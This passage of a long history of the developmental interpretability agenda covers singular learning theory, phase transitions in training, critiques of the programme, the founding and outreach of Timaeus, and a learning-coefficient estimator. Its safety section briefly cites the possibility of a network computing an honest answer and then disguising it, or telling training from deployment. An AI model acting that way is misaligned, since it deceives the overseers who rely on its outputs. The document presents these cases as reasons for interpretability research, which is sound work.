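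The authors next argued that transitions should be easy to find, drawing on statistical physics, which distinguishes two kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, such as water freezing, a system jumps from one state to another. In a second-order transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, the state changes continuously, but some measurable quantities grow without limit near the critical point and order appears over large distances. The authors pointed to these signs of second-order transitions. SLT offered two quantities to watch, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the model's fit to the data varies across the posterior. The authors admitted they didn't know how to invent finer ones.

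They also argued that transitions might be universal across networks. Biology is possible because every mouse's organs fit together in the same way, even though each mouse is unique. Interpretability needs similar regularity, because if each network developed its own internal mechanisms, nothing learned about one would help with the next. In physics, a fluid and a magnet can obey the same mathematical laws near a second-order transition. The researchers hoped to connect this kind of universality to the regularity that interpretability needs.

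In October 2023, in the discussion under *Announcing Timaeus*, Murfet classified the Bayesian transitions of SLT as first-order. However, the divergences and universality classes that the July argument borrowed from physics belong to second-order transitions. This does little to weaken the claim about detection, since a jump is easy to notice if one is measuring the right thing. It weakens the claim about universality more, because without the support from physics, that claim has to rest on direct evidence that different networks form similar circuits.

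If transitions are common, detectable and similar across networks, researchers could keep a record of them. Each entry would describe one change small enough to understand, and together the entries would explain the finished network.

### The embryo and the proof

The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by tracing the main steps of its growth from an embryo. The comparison is meant to show that a complicated system that assembles itself may be easier to understand from its history than from its final state. Naomi Saphra had already applied this idea to machine learning in her essay "Interpretability Creationism", which the proposal cited. A commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, quoted her advice to repeat any analysis of a trained model on several checkpoints (copies saved during training). Hoogland replied that the proposal differed mainly in its emphasis on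 phase transitions as SLT describes them, and that much of the early work would be what Saphra recommended. The proposal also acknowledged a debt to René Thom, the founder of catastrophe theory, and called his programme for explaining biological form inspiring, if controversial.

The second analogy, the Curry-Howard correspondence, comes from logic, one of Murfet's earlier fields. It precisely matches proofs with programs. For example, to prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", one assumes "A and B", extracts B, extracts A, and joins them in the new order. If A and B are read as types of data, the same steps describe a program that takes a pair of items, picks out the second, picks out the first, and returns them in that order. The program's text records how it was constructed, and each step corresponds to a rule of deduction.

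In the analogy, the transitions of a training run correspond to the deduction rules, and their sequence corresponds to the transcript. This is a stronger claim than the biological comparison, since it means the history could in some sense *be* the program the network runs. The authors expected the transcript to supply only the form of that program, and knowledge that is less universal and "more perceptual" to supply its content.

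For now, the comparison with logic is only a "guiding intuition", as the agenda called it. Logic has a few deduction rules, all known in advance, but nobody has a list of the possible transitions in a neural network. Nor has anyone proved that two networks with the same list of transitions would compute the same thing. The agenda mentioned preliminary work by Clift and colleagues and by Waring, but on a different class of learning machines.

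### The conjecture

The discussion so far concerns training, whereas SLT describes a posterior. The agenda connects the two with the conjecture that most of the changes during training that deep learning researchers call phase transitions are "genuine phase transitions in the sense of SLT".

The authors acknowledged that this link wasn't obvious. A single training run is like the path of a single particle, and physicists don't speak of phase transitions in one particle. They expected a link because, in their view, the geometry of the loss causes both kinds of change. It determines where the posterior can settle and where gradient descent slows down. They said the details had been checked by hand in the toy model of superposition, and they planned to test the conjecture more widely.

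Chen, Murfet and colleagues defined both terms three months later. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps from one region, α, to another, β, as the amount of data grows. A dynamical transition happens within one training run. The network spends some time near a critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero, so training stalls) and later is near another, with no third critical point in between. On a graph of the loss, this usually appears as two plateaus with a drop between them.

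They then restated the conjecture as the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have underlying Bayesian transitions between the same two phases. The converse need not hold, since a posterior may make transitions that no training run follows, such as the one from pentagon to hexagon. The new version also dropped the word "most", which makes it a stronger claim than the July version.

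### Why lower loss and higher complexity are enough

Murfet explained the mathematical case for the hypothesis to a commenter on the Timaeus announcement. He wrote that for sufficiently large n, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian transition is that the second solution must have the higher local learning coefficient.

The reason is the trade-off between loss and λ in the free energy formula. Write L for the lowest loss in a region, and ignore for a moment the constants, which depend partly on the prior. The free energies of α and β are then equal when

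n / log n = [λ(β) − λ(α)] / [L(α) − L(β)]

Training has moved the network from α to β and lowered the loss, so the denominator is positive. If β also had the lower λ, the right-hand side would be negative, and no number of data points above one could satisfy the equation. The posterior would favor β from the start, with no switch. If β has the higher λ, the right-hand side is positive. Because n / log n grows without limit, there is a crossing point as long as the ratio is at least about 2.7. When the two losses are close, the crossing comes at a large n, where the constants matter less and the formula is more reliable.

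In one toy-model run, the network began with four arrows in a square and simply guessed the average value of a fifth feature. It then moved to a pentagon, which represents the fifth feature properly. The loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069 and the local learning coefficient rose by about 2, so the ratio is about 56 and the crossing comes at n ≈ 327. With the constants included, Chen and colleagues put it at about 380. (They had to estimate the square's λ, and the square is where the loss isn't analytic.)

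They had trained this network on a fixed set of 1,000 data points, so 380 doesn't correspond to any moment in the run. The hypothesis implies only that a Bayesian learner, given more and more data, would have moved from the square to the pentagon at about 380 data points. The theory therefore doesn't predict the training step at which a network will change.

Using this method, Chen and colleagues concluded that all the dynamical transitions they saw in the toy model probably had Bayesian antecedents, except for two at small n where they couldn't tell. So the July statement that the relationship had been verified by hand was slightly too strong.

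The hypothesis requires λ to rise, but finding the same pattern in a bigger network would do little to single the hypothesis out, because other theories also predict it. Chen and colleagues themselves review a long line of work on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step such as ReLU between layers. These networks also move from simple, poor solutions to complicated, good ones, and researchers can show this without mentioning a posterior.

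The free energy formula gives a more specific condition. If a posterior makes several transitions in succession, each must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before, since otherwise the later transition would have come first. The toy-model runs fit this pattern. But deep linear networks also learn their strongest features first, so even this test may not clearly distinguish the theories.

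The prior is a further complication because, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes, changing it can delay a Bayesian transition or remove it altogether. Ordinary training has no explicit prior, so a researcher must choose one before asking whether a given drop in the loss has a Bayesian antecedent. This choice can determine the answer when n is small, but makes little difference when n is large.

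### S-shaped curves

Murfet was replying to a commenter who had asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in training networks other than toy models. The commenter wrote that many real loss curves are S-shaped, but that such a curve can arise without any change in the minimum of something like an energy. The commenter thought induction heads probably formed through a different effect, in which each part of a useful mechanism helps little until the other parts exist.

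Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Let a network have parameters a and b, and let its loss be ½(1 − ab)², so that it wants their product to be 1. The slope for a is proportional to b, and the slope for b is proportional to a. If both start small, each barely moves because the other is small. Write p for the product ab. When a and b start equal and follow the slope downhill smoothly, p obeys the equation

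dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation, which produces the standard S-shaped curve of population growth. Starting from p = 0.01, the loss is still 0.43 at time 1 but falls to 0.0005 by time 4. An observer would see a plateau and then a sudden drop, even though the landscape never changed and no new data arrived.

Murfet answered by separating the two meanings of the term. The S-shaped curve is a dynamical transition, for which he thought deep learning researchers had no agreed definition. The Bayesian transition is different, and he agreed that the link between the two was not obvious. He then gave the argument about λ and said that researchers could estimate λ on both sides of a drop, even in networks where a proof was not feasible, as his group was doing for induction heads. He also cited work by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob on networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic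 on a clock face) as evidence for a Bayesian transition there. He conceded that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks, but thought one could be reasonably confident that they exist.

The commenter accepted most of this, and speculated that a Bayesian transition would be easy to prove for the toy cases with several parts. Murfet thought so too, though he hadn't read the post on them closely. The proof may be harder than they supposed, because Chen and colleagues' comparison of free energies assumes that the loss in each region is lowest at an interior point. In the two-number example, the plateau lies near a = b = 0, a saddle point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. No region around this saddle has its lowest loss there, so the comparison doesn't directly apply to the plateau.

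The commenter also wished that people who write "phase transition" would specify whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more exact. This would have helped the July post, because its examples came mostly from papers that report sudden changes in training, but its theory was about posteriors. A reader who accepted the examples could easily think they were already evidence for the theory.

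### What detecting transitions was for

The agenda noted that many proposals for aligning advanced AI depend on being able to look inside it, for example to find out whether a network has computed an honest answer and then disguised it, which concepts it uses when it plans, or whether it can tell training from deployment. It compared this with program verification, where engineers know that checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to guarantee that software does what they think it does.

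Their modest aim was to find out when a structural change happens, which weights it involves, and how it relates to the structures already present. Researchers would then know when and where to apply other tools, so making a system safe would take fewer resources. The more ambitious aim was to prevent dangerous transitions. In *Developmental Interpretability*, a page dated 3 July, Hoogland (2023) had already listed preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities among the tools' purposes. Ideally, developers could stop misaligned values from forming, or abort a training run when they saw such a transition.

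Mikhail Samin, a commenter, asked whether one could recognise a coming transition before it happened, and suggested that a network might slowly assemble an algorithm long before the loss showed it. Murfet found this plausible. He said that training and test loss lag behind the underlying change, and that in the group's limited experience with the toy model, the learning coefficient gave an earlier signal. He didn't know whether it was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form, but he guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself. That would be enough for diagnosis, but a developer who wanted to prevent the structure from forming might still have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain on different data.

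John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the authors had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so outside observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. At a transition it changes suddenly and extrapolation fails. In his view, transitions therefore matter most for safety, whatever share of the network's structure forms during them.

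Wentworth called his version hand-wavy, and it assumes that the people watching are measuring the right things. A slow drift in something nobody tracks could go just as badly. But if he is right, the agenda could still be worthwhile even if most structure forms gradually. His argument applies to any sudden change in behaviour, including the S-shaped curves of the previous example, so it is a good reason to watch for jumps during training but doesn't particularly support the Bayesian account of them.

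### The "Axes of Failure" and the six-month plan

The authors asked of their own story whether it was true, and listed the simplest ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Too infrequent: only a small fraction of important structures form in transitions. Induction heads might, while almost everything else develops gradually.
- Too frequent: some subset of the weights is almost always in transition, and nobody can tell which changes matter.
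- Too large: many transitions involve most of the network and can't be broken down, so researchers have to interpret the whole thing again each time.
- Too isolated: important structures do form in transitions, but nobody can fit them together into an account of the final network.

They offered evidence only against the third. Earlier researchers had found that networks can perform very well even when training can adjust them in only a few directions in parameter space, and that deleting many of a network's weights often does little harm. Both findings suggest that changes may be fairly local, but they don't settle the matter, because a change confined to a few directions can still alter almost every weight.

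Under the Timaeus announcement, another commenter also worried about frequency, suggesting that a detector would go off all the time and that only understanding the transitions would help with alignment. Murfet replied that transitions probably vary in scale. Large ones, like the onset of in-context learning, change how the whole network computes and are easy to see. Small ones, such as a single feature entering superposition, are hard to see, so he didn't expect them to overwhelm anyone. He added that the approach could also fail if there were a few large transitions that need no new theory to find, then a long gap, and then the ones that matter for alignment, so small that finding them takes enormous computing power or very sophisticated ideas.

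In the announcement, the Timaeus team wrote that even real transitions might not be visible to naive probes. If so, a smooth loss curve is weak evidence against transitions, which makes the agenda harder to refute. A sceptic can reasonably ask what observation would count against it.

The plan had two phases. In the first, six-month phase, the team would assemble a library of transitions and check its ideas against them. It would finish analyzing the toy model, do the same for induction heads, and then study a range of models, from vision to code, whose final circuits researchers already knew. For each of these, it would detect the transitions, save checkpoints, apply mechanistic interpretability to those checkpoints, and compare the results with the circuits in the finished network.

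The team would also try to sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones, terms taken from catastrophe theory. In the function x⁴ + ax², a is the control variable, and x, which follows the minimum as a changes, is the state variable. Sorting a network's weights this way would turn the geometrical picture into an account of which parts of the network drive a change and which respond. In the second phase, the team would develop new theoretical and experimental measures of the structures that form.

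The team wrote that by the end of the six months they should have a clear idea of whether the agenda "has legs". But in the grant application they expected to have enough evidence by then to confirm that it was viable, and to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. A funder reading the application might have wondered what result would have led the team to stop. The application also included a confidential assessment of whether the work could speed up AI capabilities. The team considered this risk quite low for the first year but was less sure about it after that.

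In his first report to donors on the plan, posted on his Manifund page, Hoogland (2026) marked the work on the toy model and induction heads as complete. He wrote that the sorting into state and control variables still had to be done, and he repeated that sentence in his final report on the grant. He called the project a major success and said that its main predictions had held in several settings. That judgement needs to be checked against the experiments.

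### Kosoy's missing pieces

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the agenda around December 2024 and called it one of the most interesting in alignment. She liked its attempt to understand deep learning "head on", with a powerful mathematical tool and a balance of theory and experiment. Her first reservation was that it centred on phase transitions. She thought explaining why neural networks generalize was important enough to be the central aim, and that SLT might do this whether or not networks undergo phase transitions.

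Her first reason was that any alignment method has to work in situations the system wasn't trained on, so the designers need to know under what conditions it will. Her second was that human behaviour comes from human values through a learning process in the brain. If one theory of generalization covered both brains and networks, it might help people specify how a machine should infer those values from what humans do.

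None of the four authors answered her in the thread. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues came closer to her emphasis in their 2025 position paper, which argued that networks can fit the same data and then behave differently on new inputs. Wentworth's argument supports the opposite emphasis. If the danger lies in being surprised during training, a theory of generalization that never mentioned transitions would miss what he cares about. The two views are compatible, but they would lead a small team to run different experiments first.

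Kosoy also thought SLT lacked two key pieces. One was an account of what is special about neural networks, since the theory covers every singular model, most of which are useless for writing code or translating French. She wondered whether some universality property makes transformers (the architecture behind current language models) about as good as a learning machine can be, or whether their learning coefficients match another measure of simplicity that has an independent justification.

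The other gap was the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. Exact Bayesian inference requires more computation than any computer can perform, so real networks must do something else. Kosoy suggested looking at algorithms that move through parameter space and, given enough time, sample from the posterior. Perhaps some geometric quantity determines how long they take, as λ determines how much data a learner needs.

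*Almost Bayesian* (2025) attempts something similar. It models the long-run movement of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with the learning coefficient describing the pores, and reports experiments that support this model. It leaves adaptive optimizers, the variants of SGD commonly used for large models, to future work. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* leaves open whether an extended notion of singularity could explain how SGD moves among solutions that are nearly, but not exactly, optimal.

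Researchers within the agenda have mostly worked around the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes their usual method, which is to treat training as an idealised Bayesian process, derive a prediction from SLT, and test it on ordinarily trained networks. This is a reasonable approach, but each success supports only the prediction tested. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the researchers treat the neighbourhood of a point on the training path as a small Bayesian model in its own right, with a bell-shaped prior centred on that point to keep their samples close to it. They can then measure the geometry around a network at any stage of training without explaining how SGD brought it there or whether a posterior would have followed the same path.

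## Amsterdam, Oxford and the founding of Timaeus, autumn 2023

The researchers who proposed the July agenda spent the autumn of 2023 looking for people to work on it. They helped run events in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford, and announced a nonprofit called Timaeus between the last two.

### Amsterdam: four days on one paper

The University of Amsterdam hosted an informal workshop on its science campus from Monday 18 to Thursday 21 September. In its first progress report, from February 2024, Timaeus described the workshop as a joint event with collaborators at the university. One collaborator was Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a geometer and postdoc there, who put the programme on his website and gave four of the ten talks.

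The organisers of the University of Amsterdam's 2023 programme *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* mainly aimed to understand a paper by Lau, Murfet and Wei, both in theory and in practice. The paper, which came out that August, describes a way to estimate the local learning coefficient in real networks.

| Day | Talks | Discussion and group work |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Machine learning and its mysteries (Zach Furman); Bayesian statistics (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel); regular and singular models (Pepin Lehalleur); analytic geometry and singularities (Louis Jaburi); the learning coefficient (Pepin Lehalleur) | Why standard learning theory falls short for deep learning; SGD and Bayesian inference |
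| Tuesday | The main results of SLT; phase transitions in the posterior (both Pepin Lehalleur) | Questions on Monday's material; phase transitions in deep learning generally |
| Wednesday | The paper itself (Furman); computing the estimate in practice (Stan van Wingerden) | Free afternoon |
| Thursday | Computing learning coefficients with algebraic geometry (no speaker named) | Writing code for the estimate; the proofs and assumptions of SLT |

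The organisers set Monday aside for background because they expected an audience from machine learning, statistics and singularity theory. The morning introduced loss functions for the geometers, and the afternoon covered singularities for the programmers.

The speakers were to use the ADE singularities as examples if there was time. Many geometers already know this classical list of the simplest singularities, which includes x² + y², x² + y⁴ and x² + y⁶. The region where x² + y⁴ is below ε has a width of about ε^(1/2) in one direction and ε^(1/4) in the other, so its area is about ε^(3/4) and the learning coefficient λ is 3/4. For the three functions in order, λ is 1, 3/4 and 2/3, decreasing as the minimum gets flatter.

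The organisers planned a Tuesday morning discussion of two objections a newcomer might raise. The first was that singularities have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, so they shouldn't affect a probability distribution. The second was that computers store numbers with finite precision, which should blur out any singularity.

The cross-shaped example, K = w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1, resolves both. The crossing point has no area, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, every point with both parameters between −0.1 and 0.1 is within the tolerance. This small square is 1% of the parameter space and contains about 18% of the good parameters. Rounding each parameter to three decimal places hardly changes these shares. Rounding matters only when the tolerance is so tight that the arms of the cross are no wider than the gaps between stored numbers.

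Thursday was for what the organisers called the fine print, and their topics for the day were research questions. Watanabe's textbook contains an example that breaks one of the theory's conditions, the limit on how much the log-likelihood ratio may vary, and the free energy formula fails for it. The organisers asked whether one could understand this failure and generalise it. They also asked whether a large multiplicity m ever makes a practical difference, and what it implies about the learning coefficient if the true distribution has a symmetry that many of the model's parameter settings share. Watanabe had shown that WBIC, his estimate of the free energy, should be more accurate for models with a property he calls odd parity, and the organisers wondered whether anyone could see this in practice.

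A geometer could go home and work on several of these, which most introductory courses don't make possible. The last is also easy to test on a computer, so it would suit a geometer and a programmer working together.

The organisers didn't mention alignment or AI safety in the programme or on the web page. On the University of Amsterdam page, they presented SLT as a way to understand why neural networks work at all, and developmental interpretability as a more ambitious programme that they would only have time to cover briefly. This made it easy for mathematicians to attend, since they didn't need an opinion about the dangers of AI. It also means we can infer little about their interest in alignment from their attendance, although Gietelink Oldenziel and van Wingerden were there to talk about it over lunch.

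### Melbourne: a weekend of experiments

On 7 and 8 October, AI Safety Melbourne held a hackathon on developmental interpretability at the University of Melbourne with Responsible AI Development and Timaeus, whose founders announced it two weeks later. Participants didn't need to know the theory, but the organisers recommended experience with Python and PyTorch, the standard tools for deep learning. The organisers supplied an introduction, a list of open problems and demonstration notebooks, and participants formed groups on the day. A demo day followed in November for those who wanted to show work in progress.

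This format suits programmers better than geometers, but it quickly led to a result. Nina Rimsky, now Nina Panickssery, and Dmitry Vaintrob wrote up the study of modular addition that Murfet was soon citing as evidence for a Bayesian transition. Hoogland told AXRP a year later that he recalled the title of their post mentioning the Melbourne hackathon. He said that they had varied the size of the task a network had to memorise and found a very clean correlation with its learning coefficient. If he remembered the title correctly, one of the shortest and cheapest events of 2023 produced the best-documented research to come out of any of them.

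### The first team and its money

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel published *Announcing Timaeus* on 22 October, writing that they had begun planning the organisation in June. They named it after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to the regular solids. They conceded that Plato was wrong about this but liked his idea that mathematics can explain nature.

In the version they posted on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the core team had four members. Murfet was research director, Hoogland was executive director, Van Wingerden managed operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel managed strategy and outreach. They had just hired two research assistants, Sai Niranjan and George Wang. The team worked remotely, mostly through online seminars and a chat server, and met in person at events.

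Timaeus had two advisers, Evan Hubinger and David "Davidad" Dalrymple. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had supervised Timaeus's executive director, Hoogland, at MATS. The founders also named Hubinger as one of four people who led their first grant, along with Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Such overlap is common in a small field, but it means that Hubinger's support as mentor, adviser and funder doesn't amount to three independent endorsements.

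The grant came through Manifund and paid for the six-month plan from July. The founders gave its size as $142,000. The Manifund profile page *Jesse Hoogland* lists eight donations totalling $144,650, including one of $100,000. Without the last donation, of $3,000, the total is $141,650, so the founders probably wrote their figure before that donation arrived. They said they could use another $500,000, and that if the research went well they would try to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

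They also named 13 collaborators, with the caveat that being on the list didn't imply agreement with Timaeus's views:

- Four academics past the doctorate: Susan Wei, a statistician in Melbourne; Calin Lazaroiu, a mathematical physicist with posts in Madrid and Bucharest; Pepin Lehalleur; and Tom Burns, a neuroscientist at a mathematics institute at Brown University.
- Five doctoral students at Melbourne: Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani.
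- Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a research assistant in an AI safety laboratory in Cambridge.
- Three independent AI safety researchers: Liam Carroll, Jake Mendel and Zach Furman.

At least eight of the 13 were current or former members of Murfet's circle in Melbourne. The new mathematicians were Lazaroiu and Pepin Lehalleur, who both came from outside Melbourne and the alignment community and work in fields close to the geometry behind SLT. The founders didn't say how they had met either of them. By September, Pepin Lehalleur knew the theory well enough to teach its main results, so he must have started learning it before the Amsterdam workshop, but it's unclear whether he started before, during or after the Berkeley summit.

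### Murfet's place in the team

The copy of *Announcing Timaeus* on LessWrong now lists a core team of three. It no longer names Murfet as research director, but credits him with establishing the agenda to which Timaeus contributes. It also no longer lists the five Melbourne doctoral students as collaborators or mentions a plan for a course at the university.

The EA Forum version is almost certainly the original. The team had already listed Murfet as one of its four core members in the Manifund application, written in the summer. Under the LessWrong post, he replied to an offer of help as someone responsible for building the organisation. He wrote that he had plenty of experience running an academic group, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". He asked to meet people who had run distributed research groups or balanced fundamental research with product development.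 He was also getting advice within his university, but colleagues there couldn't help with all the hard parts because Timaeus wasn't purely academic.

In February 2024, Timaeus described a core team of three that continued to work closely with Murfet's research group in Melbourne. Murfet had therefore stepped back, at least formally, at some point in the four months after the announcement. In late January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed him under the University of Melbourne and his co-author Hoogland under Timaeus. Murfet joined the staff of Timaeus soon afterwards.

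There seems to be no public explanation for the change. Most of the edits to the announcement loosen the link between Timaeus and the University of Melbourne, so the university may have had rules or worries about a professor holding a post at an outside nonprofit. That's a guess, and it doesn't explain why Wei, who was also on Melbourne's staff, stayed on the list. The work may not have changed much. Hoogland told AXRP in November 2024 that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory while Timaeus ran the experiments and tried to scale the tools to the largest models.

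### What the summit contributed to the founding

The summit took place in the month when planning began, and three of the four founders were among its advertised speakers. In their application to Manifund, the team listed the summit first among their past work, ahead of their posts and Murfet's seminars, and wrote that it had "culminated in" the July agenda. They also mentioned more than 30 hours of recorded lectures. They had no other funding at the time, though they had applied to two other funds. The four had no organisation yet, so having just run a two-week event with some 40 people attending in person must have helped their case with donors.

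The summit doesn't explain how the team or its ideas came about. None of the four first heard of the theory in Berkeley, and Murfet's plan for using it in alignment came from his earlier seminars. Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland had already written together about SLT for the alignment community. The founders gave only the month when planning began, so it may have started before the lectures. Timaeus said that its first two papers, on the learning coefficient and on the toy model, were mostly or entirely finished before the launch.

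Most likely, an existing group used the summit to test whether its members could work together and whether other people were interested. Without the summit, the four would probably still have tried to start something, but later and with less to show funders.

### The argument for recruiting scientists

*Announcing Timaeus* said that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors. The founders expected young people in the field to grow into these roles eventually, but thought the problem too large and urgent to wait. They wanted to persuade established scientists to spend some of their time on AI safety, and thought SLT would serve as a "natural bridge" because it uses ideas that mathematicians and physicists already know. They planned to start newcomers on concrete projects. They also hoped to pilot a graduate course in Melbourne in late 2024, called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety"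 and modelled on the mathematical methods courses that physics students take. Mention of this course later disappeared from the LessWrong version of the announcement.

The weak point is the emphasis on seniority. An experienced geometer can judge which problems in geometry are worth a doctoral student's three years, but that judgement doesn't carry over to alignment, where researchers still disagree about what would count as progress. A professor who switches fields brings technical skill and experience of supervising students, but is otherwise a beginner at first. Murfet needed several years and a great deal of reading to learn the field. The plan to use concrete projects therefore makes sense, because someone else can choose the problem while the newcomer learns.

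The founders saw two ways Timaeus could do harm by speeding up AI capabilities. Its research could produce a better theory of how networks learn, which could help companies build stronger ones. Its outreach could also bring in scientists to work on safety who might end up making AI more powerful. On the outreach risk, the founders argued that scientists were already starting to think about AI safety as the risks became more visible, and that a broad range of them would become interested whatever Timaeus did. In their view, the open questions were when these scientists would start to contribute and what they would work on.

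If the scientists are coming anyway, outreach does less harm than it seems to, but it also does less good, because it brings them in only somewhat earlier. The case for outreach then rests mainly on the other half of the founders' answer, that it can influence what people work on. This is plausible, since a mathematician who arrives through a workshop on interpretability is more likely to work on interpretability than one who arrives through a job at an AI company. But neither the founders nor anyone else offered evidence of how long the effect lasts.

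On the first worry, they mostly promised future action. They were taking advice from other alignment researchers and said they would have "institutional forms" in place to manage the risk by the end of the six-month project. A commenter asked whether they would consider not publishing by default, given that interpretability might help people build dangerous systems before anyone could control them. The team replied that it didn't publish by default, decided project by project, and saw no significant risk in its current projects. Another commenter favoured a strong presumption in favour of publishing such research. In its February report, Timaeus didn't return to the subject or describe any new arrangements.

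### Oxford: a week at Wytham Abbey

The largest event of the autumn ran from 5 to 12 November at Wytham Abbey, a historic house at Oxford where participants could stay. The organisers invited applications on 25 August and presented the conference as an expansion of the Berkeley summit (van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, 2023). They planned to cover the basics of SLT and developmental interpretability, discuss the latest results, and give people a chance to contribute.

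The conference was free, and Wytham Abbey paid for food, lodging and transport from Oxford. Participants paid their own way to Oxford, though the organisers offered to try to help anyone who couldn't afford it. The organisers strongly recommended reading introductory material such as Carroll's posts beforehand, and suggested several of the recorded Berkeley lectures. Participants didn't have to master algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and physics before coming.

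The Oxford hosts also addressed a question many academics would have had, whether participants needed to believe that AI threatens human survival. The hosts said they believed superintelligent AI would be a serious risk to humanity and were doing this research to reduce it. But they thought the science was of broad interest, and people were welcome to learn or contribute "on their own terms". Sceptical mathematicians would therefore know the hosts' views and could still attend. The Amsterdam programme had left out AI risk.

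More people wanted to attend the conference than the house could hold. Van Wingerden and colleagues later added a note that it was full, and offered latecomers some talks online or possibly a single day's visit. They don't seem to have published the number of participants, so it is unclear how many people wanted to come.

Timaeus later wrote that the conference had brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, but didn't give their names or disciplines. People on the October list of collaborators were based in the first three countries: Lazaroiu had a post in Madrid, Pepin Lehalleur worked in Amsterdam, and Murfet's group was in Melbourne. Watanabe and most of his students were in Japan. These may not have been the people who came, but the countries are at least as consistent with a gathering of existing contacts as with an influx of new recruits.

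A two-day programme for senior researchers followed, in which Timaeus introduced them to long-term open problems in one subfield of its agenda. Timaeus didn't name the subfield, but the February report describes two new directions that would fit, both of which the team called "ambitious multi-year research programs". The first, structural generalization, is the study of how a network's predictions change when its inputs change, and which internal structures are responsible. The team expected this to need real theoretical progress in SLT. The second, the geometry of program synthesis, uses SLT to study which solutions a learning system is biased towards, in the hope of explaining why a system might come to pursue goals or seek power.

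### How the formats compare

| Format | Length | Who could take part | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lectures (Berkeley, first week) | Five days | Anyone with an internet connection | Listened and asked questions |
| Workshop around one paper (Amsterdam) | Four days | People from three disciplines | Studied a theory, its fine print and its code |
| Hackathon (Melbourne) | Two days | Anyone, ideally with programming experience | Chose a problem and ran experiments |
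| Residential conference (Oxford) | A week | Applicants, until the house was full | Heard new results and lived alongside the researchers |
| Problem session (Oxford) | Two days | Senior researchers | Learned about long-term open problems |

Open lectures reach the most people and are easy to reuse. The Oxford organisers, for example, suggested the Berkeley recordings as preparation. But lectures require little of the audience. Filan told Hoogland on his podcast, AXRP, that he had enjoyed the Berkeley event even though he "didn't even go to the fun bit". He learned the theory well and continued to host the podcast.

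The Amsterdam format looks better suited to mathematicians. By the end of the week, a geometer had seen the main theorems, knew which assumptions were doubtful, and had a page of open questions. The format also needs only a room and a few people willing to prepare talks. But it can lead a mathematician to work on SLT without ever thinking about alignment, which would help the theory but do little for the founders' main purpose.

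A problem session suits people who already have students and choose their own questions. A professor can take up an open problem without resigning, for example by giving it to a doctoral student the next month. But the effects are slow and hard to trace, because a paper on singularities that appears three years later may not mention a weekend workshop in Oxford.

In his account of outreach in 2024, Hoogland also described a method that doesn't need an event. He would look at another researcher's agenda, work out which of its questions SLT might help to answer, and talk to that person. This is close to what Gietelink Oldenziel had done with Murfet by email. The method has the best-documented success of any here, though only in one case.

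By February 2024 Timaeus had also given talks at ten organisations, including DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three were universities (Carnegie Mellon, Monash and Melbourne), one was the Topos Institute, and the rest were AI companies or groups connected with AI safety. The academic share was rather small for an organisation that wanted to open a route into academia, although the Amsterdam and Oxford events partly made up for this.

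### Still short of senior people

In the same report, Timaeus said that it was now much more confident in its research. Its first need was senior researchers who could "set research directions and lead projects", and it also needed computing power and money. It had six staff: the core team of three, two research assistants and a research lead. It was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and had enough money to last until October. A later appeal on Manifund asked for $670,000 and had brought in $80,680 by the final report on the page *Jesse Hoogland*. Grants from other funders, including the UK AI Security Institute, kept the organisation going until it merged into Resolution in 2026.

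The shortage doesn't prove that the autumn's outreach failed. Only three months had passed since Oxford, and few professors could change jobs that fast even if they wanted to. Timaeus was asking them to leave secure posts for badly paid ones with eight months of funding. Murfet, the researcher who best fitted the description, was still employed by his university.

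## Tests of the research line, and its critics

When Timaeus reported growing confidence in its research in February 2024, much of the evidence came from one estimator, which Lau and colleagues had devised for the local learning coefficient λ. Most of the later experiments use this estimator or something derived from it, so their results can be no more reliable than the estimator.

### How the estimator works

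The estimator solves the free energy formula for λ. Near a solution w*, the local free energy is about nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting the first term and dividing by log n gives approximately λ. But the free energy is an integral over all nearby settings of the weights, which nobody can compute for a network with millions of weights.

The theory considers a small ball around w*, but it's awkward to keep a random process inside it, so the researchers first replaced the ball with a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² for moving away from w*. A larger γ pulls the process back more strongly.

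Next they replaced the integral with an average, using the idea behind Watanabe's WBIC. Suppose one flattens the posterior by weighting each w by exp(−nβLₙ(w)), with β less than 1. The average of nLₙ(w) over this flatter distribution is about nLₙ(w*) + λ/β. If β = 1/log n, this comes to nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, which matches the leading terms of the free energy. Rearranging gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

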